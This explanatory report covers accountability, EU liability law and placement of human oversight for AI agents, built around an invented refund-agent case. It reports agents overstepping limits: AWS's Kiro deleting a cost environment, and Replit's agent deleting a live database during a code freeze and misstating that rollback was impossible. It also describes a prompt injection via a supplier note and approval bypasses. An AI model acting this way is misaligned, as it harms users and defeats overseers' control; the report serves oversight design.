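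The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

These two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for using it properly, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. In the refund case, the engineer knows that a model can't apply a rule missing from its context, but assumes the retailer's staff will catch the wrong payments. The customer-service manager expects to answer for wrong payments, but assumes the agent knows the policy. Neither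 the engineer nor the manager has both kinds of understanding, so neither satisfies the tracing condition.

Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident but is still responsible for deciding to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators similarly must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. An employee who notices that the review screen hides the order record should therefore report it, after which the duty belongs to whoever can change the screen.

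The condition requires only one such person, which seems too lenient for a composed system. An engineer who understands the whole refund agent and accepts being answerable for it might satisfy the condition even if the policy manager still has no way to correct a rule. The table instead requires a match for every decision.

### Should one person own the system?

Managers often hear that every AI system should have one named human owner, and this has clear advantages. When many people contributed to a failure, a named owner can't shift responsibility to the others. Customers and auditors know whom to ask, and the owner has the authority to stop the agent without calling a meeting first. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* adds that without explicit accountability, it is unclear who should build the lessons from a failure into the agent's work. But McKinsey also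 distinguishes the owner of the platform from the people accountable for using an agent in their own workflow.

Naming a human may also discourage staff from holding the software responsible. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, describe a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented AI as an "employee", managers identified 18% fewer errors, assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and assigned 8 points more to the AI. The study, by the consultancy BCG, tested how the software was labelled rather than whether a human was named, so it supports the advice only indirectly.

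The main objection to naming an owner is that the owner may have no control. Aviation has named who is responsible for decades. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish argues that control has meanwhile spread to flight computers and their designers, but that responsibility has not changed to match.

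Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, illustrates her point. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor, but not on this plane. Certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have malfunctioned. They did make a serious mistake, because the way out of a stall is to lower the nose and one of them kept raising it. But they had no power over the sensors or over how the rules defined a working autopilot. (Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.)

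In *Who should own AI?*, Smith (2026) makes a similar objection for companies. Drawing on a survey of 2,891 European leaders by Catalyst, a non-profit that studies workplaces, Smith argues that effective governance depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority. A survey of leaders can show how companies distribute accountability now, but not which arrangement prevents more errors.

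Naming an owner is good advice if the owner is someone who must answer for the system and get failures repaired, but not if that person is expected to hold every duty or take all the blame. For the refund agent, the director who signed the contract would probably be a better owner than the more obvious choice, the customer-service manager, provided that the contract gives the retailer access to the logs and a right to demand changes. The manager can stop the agent but can't change its instructions or make the software firm do anything. The manager should keep the power to stop the agent, since the director may be unavailable when someone needs to use it.

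### The AWS outage

A dispute at Amazon in early 2026 shows how assigning responsibility depends on which decision people look at. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, makes a coding agent called Kiro. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to explore their cloud costs, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had gone ahead without the usual approval from a second person.

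Amazon replied with a post blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. The interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

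The two accounts overlap a good deal. Both point to the permissions row of the table, since a narrower role would have prevented the damage whatever the agent did. Both also point to release. The employees complained about the missing second approval, and Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers use.

Amazon and the employees differ over the agent's choice. Amazon disputed the cause of the outage without addressing the reported deletion. Its comparison with other tools is right about permissions, because an engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment. But a careful engineer with that permission might have tried a smaller repair first. The employees' account therefore also points to the model, its instructions and the decision to let the agent work without intervention. A senior AWS employee called the outages small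 but "entirely foreseeable", while Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon's post contains no error rates and no record of the agent's steps, so outsiders can't check either view. Amazon also sells Kiro, and the Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, some of whom may be among those it described as sceptical of the tools.

"User error" doesn't specify which user made the error. If the engineer chose the broad role, the label is fair. If another team configured the role and the engineer didn't know, the engineer is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. "Broader permissions than expected" could describe either case.

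The sides also seemed to disagree about whether there had been a second outage. Employees told the Financial Times of an earlier one involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are consistent if the second incident affected only internal systems, but someone who read only the post would probably conclude that there was no second incident.

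A similar argument followed in March over later outages. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. A later Fortune article (2026) reported that internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, Amazon deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. This time Amazon said its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. That explanation is more useful than "user error" alone because it points to the limits on what one mistake can do, which somebody at Amazon has the power to change.

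## What the law assigns to each party

The retailer and the software firm can redraw their table of decisions, but the law assigns some duties and costs regardless of what they agree. The most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and the new Product Liability Directive, which determines who compensates people for harm from defective products. These laws give little help to a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses, but both would apply if the retailer gave the agent slightly different work.

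### Is the refund agent high-risk?

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* lists the categories: certain regulated products and their safety components, and AI in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A shop's refund agent is in none of them, so the Act doesn't require anyone to review its payments. Usually only transparency duties apply to chatbots, so since 2 August 2026 customers have had a right to know they are dealing with an AI system.

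This could change if the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments. Credit assessment is on the high-risk list, so the oversight rules would probably apply.

They would not apply yet, however, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

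The retailer may want a reviewer anyway. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dinstein and Kim suggest that approving a reimbursement may need a person, while helping a customer find a form may not. They look at the consequences of the decision, whereas the Act's list of high-risk uses mostly goes by area of use, so a wrong refund of $20,000 would be no more "high-risk" than one of $20.

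### Providers, deployers and operators

Under the Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. This is wider than the everyday meaning of "provider", which is usually a company that supplies a model, such as OpenAI. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that the Act's term "operator" includes deployers. The refund agent's "operator" in the legal sense is therefore the retailer, not the customer-service manager who runs the agent from day to day.

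Which company counts as the provider of the refund agent depends on whose name is on it. If the software firm sells the agent as its own product, it is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer commissioned the agent and runs it under its own brand, the retailer may well be both, even though its staff wrote none of the code. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles suggest. A router that picks among three companies' models is one example.

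### What oversight a high-risk system must allow

Article 14 is mainly a design duty. Under the European Commission's amended text of *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

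- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

In the instalment case, a reviewer who saw only "credit refused" could hardly interpret the output, so the screen would probably fall short.

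The list covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access, and it touches on self-control. It omits their fourth condition, fitting intentions, so a retailer that paid reviewers for each case closed would not obviously breach Article 14. The article aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company worried mainly about losing money needs its own reasons for oversight.

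Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before the deployer acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt. It does not require this second check for credit decisions.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A support employee who could approve instalment plans but not refuse them would lack the necessary authority. The article doesn't set a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case, and deployers are free to organise their own resources. Because the deployer must train and support reviewers, it should be harder to make an unprepared employee a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they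 had little control over.

The retailer would also have to monitor the system. If it had reason to think that normal use posed a risk covered by the Act, it would have to stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Applicants for instalments would have a right to know that a high-risk system was helping to decide their case.

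According to Mondaq, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 makes it a criminal offence to omit mandatory human oversight measures for a high-risk system when doing so endangers life or safety.

Logging is a shared task. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system's operation. But Article 12 lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so a provider could arguably comply without recording which model answered after a fallback, although a useful trace would include that.

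Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. The retailer controls the payment ledger but probably not the harness log or the model developer's records, so it could meet its legal duty and still be unable to reconstruct what happened in a case.

### When a modification changes the provider

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways: putting its name on the system, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer would do the third if it used the firm's refund agent to assess credit. It would then be responsible for the design duties in Article 14, even if only the firm's engineers could change the design.

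Under the July amendment, the original provider in this situation would have to give the retailer sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The firm would owe none of this if it had clearly specified that its agent must not be turned into a high-risk system. A cautious firm will probably include that restriction in its terms, so the retailer should check them before adding the instalment feature. It could end up with all the provider's duties and no right under Article 25 to the firm's help.

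The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and other components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Act leaves most of the agreement's terms to the parties, so a small software firm may have little choice but to accept a large model developer's standard contract, though the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

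### Product liability for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Products now include software, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that this covers cloud services and AI systems.

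Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A refused $200 refund doesn't qualify. The retailer can't use the directive to recover wrong payments either, because it isn't an individual.

Suppose the refund agent can also reset returned security cameras remotely. It confuses two orders and erases two years of family videos from the wrong customer's camera. Under the directive, that customer could claim her material losses, such as the cost of a data-recovery service. National law determines whether she gets anything for the videos' sentimental value.

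She could bring her claim against several companies. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable, including for defective components integrated under its control. The manufacturer of a component is also liable if that component made the product defective.

| Party | AI Act role if the agent is high-risk | Possible role in the camera case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplier of a component, usually also provider of a general-purpose model | Manufacturer of a component |
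| Software firm | Provider, if the agent carries its name | Manufacturer of the agent |
| Retailer | Deployer, and provider if the agent carries its name | Manufacturer, if it had the agent made or put its name on it |
| Manager and support employee | People to whom the retailer may assign oversight | None |

The retailer's entry in the last column is the least certain. Under the directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it has a product designed or presents itself as the maker, but courts will have to decide how this applies to an agent that customers use only on a shop's website.

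If more than one company is liable, the customer can demand the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the larger product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. The model developer could therefore defend itself by arguing that the reset tool never checked the camera's serial number. The software firm could not reduce its liability to the customer by showing that one of the retailer's employees had approved the reset, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability.

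Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect is due to software, including updates, that remains under their control. If the firm caused the erasure by changing the router last week, it could not defend itself by showing that the agent worked when the retailer bought it.

### When the directive applies

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and some law firms' summaries still do, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. An agent that gets a new model or new tools every few months might therefore soon fall under the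 new directive.

The directive does not apply directly, so each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, as of about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since completed its reform and published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

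EU member states may vary some rules. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) that most of the draft laws they reviewed keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. That defence could matter a great deal when a developer says its model's behaviour was unforeseeable.

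### Proving a defect in a system with many parts

The customer whose videos were erased still has to prove that there was a defect, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She can't see the router, the harness or the models, but the directive helps her in two ways.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. A&O Shearman reports that Germany's Act extends disclosure to third parties such as software suppliers, although a third party's refusal does not create this presumption. In a German case, a court could therefore ask the model developer for records even if the customer had sued only the software firm.

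Disclosure might produce thousands of log entries that she still can't interpret. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her and she shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut the presumption.

She may not need this rule. Erasing a stranger's camera looks like an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, which is enough for a presumption of defect. If the harm is also typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link. She would not have to prove whether the model chose the wrong camera or the harness passed on the wrong number, though that question matters to the companies when they divide liability between them.

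A product is also presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a claimant injured by a high-risk system might use a missing stop function as evidence of a defect. No court has yet had the chance to decide whether Article 14 counts as such a requirement.

These rules change how long a company should keep its records. The AI Act's minimum is six months. A product liability claimant has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company, normally up to ten years after the product reached the market. A company that deletes its logs after seven months may comply with Article 26 and have nothing left with which to rebut a presumption. (Data protection law may limit how much personal data it can keep.)

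### Blaming the AI in court

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is close to the refund case and deals directly with a company that blamed its software. The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the site had the correct rule, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case did not concern how the airline might share the loss with a supplier.

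California has barred a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. The software firm could therefore blame the retailer for a bad rule, and the retailer could blame the firm for ignoring an email. AB 316 has no formula for dividing the loss between them.

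### Who pays for a wrongly refused refund

If the agent wrongly refuses the $200 refund for the blender that arrived cracked, the customer's claim is against the retailer that sold it. The agent isn't high-risk and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the money, but the directive leaves claims under contract and other national law untouched. EU consumer law makes sellers liable for goods that were faulty on delivery, although the buyer may first have to accept a repair or replacement. The customer can support the claim with the order, a photograph of the crack, the delivery record and the retailer's refund promise, and doesn't need to know that an AI agent was involved.

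The retailer may then try to recover the cost from the software firm, and whether it can depends mostly on their contract. If the contract made the firm responsible for keeping the refund rules up to date, the retailer needs the dated email with the new rule and the version of the instructions that the agent used to support its claim. If an unannounced model change caused the error, the firm may have a claim against the model developer, subject to the developer's terms. Each claim further along the chain needs more technical evidence than the one before.

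A contract can also leave an innocent party with most of the loss. In the invented case of the sale items, the agent wrongly paid out $40,000 in a month. If the contract capped the firm's liability at $10,000, the retailer would bear the other $30,000 even if the firm had been entirely at fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a real example of losses being allocated this way, in which JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent to the client.

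Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can reduce what a liable manufacturer owes an injured person, but companies can divide that cost among themselves afterwards. A manufacturer can also agree in advance not to recover that cost from a small supplier of a defective software component, and the directive makes that waiver binding. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left out the waiver provision, and that Germany did so because existing contract law made it unnecessary.

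The retailer's contract with the firm should therefore name who updates the refund rules and how quickly, who pays for each kind of error and up to what amount, and how much notice the firm must give before the model changes. It should also give the retailer access to the harness logs for as long as customers can bring claims. Reed Smith similarly advises companies to review their terms on recourse, updates and access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

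Future legislation may leave less to these contracts. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is split on the idea. Italy's September decree already gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer.

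## Choosing the points at which a person decides

EU law doesn't require the retailer to have anyone check the refund agent's payments, so the retailer can put its people where they are most useful. It can choose from seven oversight points, which are places in the design or running of a system where a person can change what happens. They range from approving a new version before any customer uses it to reading last month's cases.

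### Before, during and after a refund

Somebody can approve each change to the system, such as new instructions, a different model or another routing threshold. This person sees the old and new versions side by side, along with the results on test cases. Anything can still be changed at this point, and one decision covers thousands of later refunds. If the software firm makes four changes a month and each takes two hours to review, the work takes eight hours a month. But test cases only cover problems that somebody thought of. An approver could easily accept a version that lacks the rule on sale items, because the previous version lacked it too.

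Setting permissions means deciding what the agent can do. The finance manager reviews tools and limits rather than individual cases, and can withdraw a tool or lower the maximum payment. This may take only an hour a month, and the limits apply even when the manager is away. However, a $300 cap blocks a correct $350 refund as well as a wrong one. The agent must also be unable to bypass the limits. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for approvals in automated workflows, gives the example of a code-merging agent that can skip the approval step if it can use the merge credential directly. Similarly, only the payment tool should have access to the refund agent's payment credential.

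Plan approval comes before any work has started, so the person can still change the whole job after reading only a page. For a single refund this adds little, because the plan is always to look up the order and then pay or refuse. It is more useful when a manufacturer recalls a blender and the agent proposes to refund 300 buyers. An employee could spend half an hour on that plan and notice that it includes people who already received a replacement. However, the agent may depart from the approved plan when a lookup returns something unexpected.

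At action approval, the reviewer sees the exact payment and can stop it, but each decision covers only one action. Checking a refund properly takes ten minutes, while clicking "approve" takes seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems and finds that most require approval for every command or call. Some offer more options than yes or no. Administrators of Cursor, a coding tool, can set it to allow an action, warn about it, require a stronger confirmation or refuse it.

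An approval button also has to control whether the action runs. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed 59 publicly shared workflows from n8n, an automation tool, and rejected every request for approval. Four workflows carried out the rejected action anyway, including one that entered its rejection branch and then set the status to "Approved". The opposite failure occurred in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, where 336 of 672 approved actions never ran because the software didn't reschedule them after a pause.

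In a test with banking tools, Deng and colleagues approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the money, but the transfer still went through in all four approved runs with each of three models. The refund agent's payment tool should therefore check again just before paying that nobody has refunded or replaced the item since the approval.

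Exception handling lets the agent work alone until a case meets a set condition, when a person takes over. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three kinds of trigger: a condition written in advance, a request from an agent that has found something unclear, and a pattern across the whole system, such as accumulating cost. The person sees the full case and the reason it stopped, and can still decide it either way. The more cases the triggers catch, the more work people have to do. The triggers won't catch a wrong refund that looks ordinary.

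Someone who inspects finished work sees the ledger entry and the message to the customer, which are better evidence than a proposal. How much they can still change depends on whether the retailer can undo the payment. If each transfer is delayed by an hour, they can cancel a mistaken one in that time, but without the delay the retailer has to ask the customer to send the money back. Asking for approval at this stage does not replace asking earlier, because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues, a request that arrives after an irreversible action notifies the person without giving them control.

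Reviewing a sample of past runs can't correct those cases, but it can improve how later ones are handled. The reviewer sees complete cases, including refusals, which a check on payments would miss. Reviewing 100 random cases a month would take about 17 hours. A sample of that size is too small to measure the error rate precisely, but large enough to find common faults. For example, if the agent mishandles every request about sale items, and these make up 2% of all cases, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one.

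### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

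Lemkin never approved the deletion, but a permission prompt might not have prevented it. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent named the command it had run, "npm run db:push", which looks like a routine database update. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the development version and the live app shared one database. A prompt would have asked him to approve an ordinary-looking command that, as far as he knew, couldn't touch live data. If he had agreed, the record would have contained a valid approval of the command even though he had never authorised the loss of his data.

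Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, explains this with three levels of authorisation. The user authorises a task, such as building an app. The system checks operations, such as running a command. The harm appears in the outcome, here an empty database. A log could contain 47 approvals without showing where they were leading. Huang attributes the Replit loss to a series of unchallenged operations, which fits the evidence less well, since the agent blamed a single command in its message. That message is also weak evidence, because the agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked.

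*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of harmless-looking steps adding up to a violation. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the attachment with the earlier copying and the user's original restriction. Similarly, the refund agent could pay three $80 refunds on a $200 blender, each of which would look fine even though the total exceeds the price.

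Replit responded with measures that did not rely on more prompts. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The database separation is a permission, so it holds whatever the user clicks. Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions as connected to the development database, where changes don't directly modify live data. Better rollback makes mistakes reversible. The planning mode lets a user discuss changes without risking the code, although SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Lemkin's own freeze had been a text instruction to the model, and nothing in the harness enforced it.

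### Plans and permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands to run without a prompt.

The contrast suggests that people pay closer attention to plans, but plans may also deserve rejection more often. A plan contains many choices, any of which the user might dislike, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision. Most prompts, as Anthropic acknowledges, probably concern safe, routine commands. To measure attention, one would need to know how many of the plans and prompts deserved rejection, and the post doesn't include those numbers. Anthropic was also using the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most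 prompts by default.

Evidence from coding sessions also suggests that plans suit human judgement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to identify who made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Reviewing a plan therefore involves decisions people already tend to make, whereas approving a shell command often involves one they have left to the agent. Each instruction also led to about ten actions, so approving a plan interrupts people much less than approving each action.

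Approving a plan helps only if the plan is specific. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Someone could approve that plan and still disagree with the result. For a recall, the refund agent's plan should list the orders, the amount for each and the total.

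Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They seem to move from approving actions to handling exceptions, which works if they are watching. Nobody at the retailer watches 10,000 refunds as they happen, so the harness has to flag the unusual ones.

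### Severity, reversibility, judgement and time

Guidance on agents usually starts with what could go wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can't approve every action as agents take on longer chains of work. It recommends that people decide at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example.

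For the refund agent, severity and reversibility are both reasons to have a person approve the payment, because a wrong payment is hard to get back. A message is easy to correct, unless it promises a refund that the retailer then has to honour. An unnecessary lookup does almost no harm, though it could if it exposed another customer's address. The retailer can prevent that by limiting lookups to the customer's own orders, without asking anybody to approve them.

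A person may not be able to judge a risky action. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A support employee can tell whether a blender was in the clearance sale if the order record is on the screen, but probably couldn't judge a new routing threshold. If nobody available can judge a decision, approval is a formality, and a test or a fixed limit is better.

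A reviewer needs enough time to read the case and must answer before the harm occurs. A customer can wait a few hours for a payment, but not for every message in a live chat. In a recall, a reviewer facing 300 separate payment prompts would have hardly any time for each. Reviewing the plan instead would give them time to think before any money is paid.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines some of these criteria into a rule. The agent escalates a case to a person if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Refund payments are hard to reverse, so this rule could send every one of them to a reviewer, however unlikely an error is. To choose which refunds to review, the retailer has to compare the chance and size of an error with the cost of checking for it.

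### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that a case contains an error, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *c* the cost of a review. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the reviewer still misses a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*. The check is cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a review costs $4 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, reviewing a $200 refund saves money on average only when the probability *p* that the refund is a mistake exceeds 4 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 2.5%.

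The threshold falls from 25% for a $20 refund to 0.25% for a $2,000 one. If the retailer could recover half of its wrong payments, the loss would fall to $100 and the threshold would rise to 5%. The assumed 80% catch rate may be too high. In an Anthropic experiment, people caught only about 14% of dangerous commands at permission prompts. If reviewers did no better with refunds, the threshold would rise to almost 15%.

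With the 80% figure, reviewing every case seems worthwhile under the rule. The agent's 340 expected errors a month are 3.4% of its cases. If every error is a wrong refund, full review would prevent $54,400 in losses a month and cost $40,000, a gain of $14,400. It would also occupy roughly ten full-time employees. The true gain is smaller because the rule omits several things.

Reviewers also block valid refunds. Suppose they wrongly block a share *f* of them, and each costs the retailer *B* in complaints and lost custom. The condition then becomes

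*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

If reviewers block 1% of valid refunds, the retailer's gain disappears once each blocked refund costs about $150. Their error rate could be much higher. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the most helpful screen turned down about 14% of legitimate requests. Half of the requests in that study were harmful, which may have made people unusually suspicious. But at 14%, a cost of only $11 per blocked refund would eliminate the gain.

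Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value. A retailer may humiliate a customer by wrongly treating a $30 claim as fraud, and an agent might refuse one group of customers more often than another. Such harms can justify a check that fails the formula. The formula also treats each case separately, but a reviewer who finds one wrongly refunded sale item may discover the missing instruction behind 200 others, which is worth far more than $200.

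### Fifty thousand prompts or 500 cases

Answering a permission prompt for each of the agent's 50,000 monthly tool calls would take a person 139 hours a month, at ten seconds per prompt. Reviewing 500 selected cases for ten minutes each would take 83 hours.

The prompts would cost about $3,300 at the same hourly rate, so they would pay for themselves if they caught 5% of the wrong refunds. It is doubtful that they would catch even that many. Four of every five prompts would concern a lookup, and the fifth might show only an order number and an amount, so neither would reveal that the item came from a clearance sale. Ten seconds per prompt is also optimistic. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 33 seconds with a screen that explained the consequence. At 33 seconds each, the retailer's 50,000 prompts would take about 460 hours.

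Reviewing selected cases can work much better if the selection is good. Suppose the retailer's rules pick out 500 cases, of which 20% are wrong. Reviewers would catch 80 of the 100 errors, saving $16,000 at a cost of $2,000, for a net gain of $14,000. That is almost as much as the $14,400 gained from reviewing all 10,000 cases. Reviewing the other 9,500 would add $400 a month to the gain and take nearly 1,600 hours.

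The 20% is invented, and the retailer would have to measure its own figure. If its rules picked cases no better than chance, the 500 would contain about 17 errors and the gain would shrink to about $700.

### Where to put people in the refund agent

The retailer could divide the work like this.

| Oversight point | Arrangement | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the system | The policy manager approves new refund rules. The firm and the retailer together approve changes to models, tools and routing. | 8 |
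| Permissions | The finance manager caps the total refund per order and limits lookups to the customer's own orders. | 1 |
| Plans | An employee approves jobs that affect many customers, such as a recall. | 1 |
| Actions and exceptions | Support employees decide about 500 flagged payments. Lookups need no approval. | 83 |
| Finished work | Nobody inspects it routinely, but each transfer waits an hour so that staff can cancel it. | 0 |
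| Past runs | The customer-service manager's team reads 100 random cases, including refusals. | 17 |

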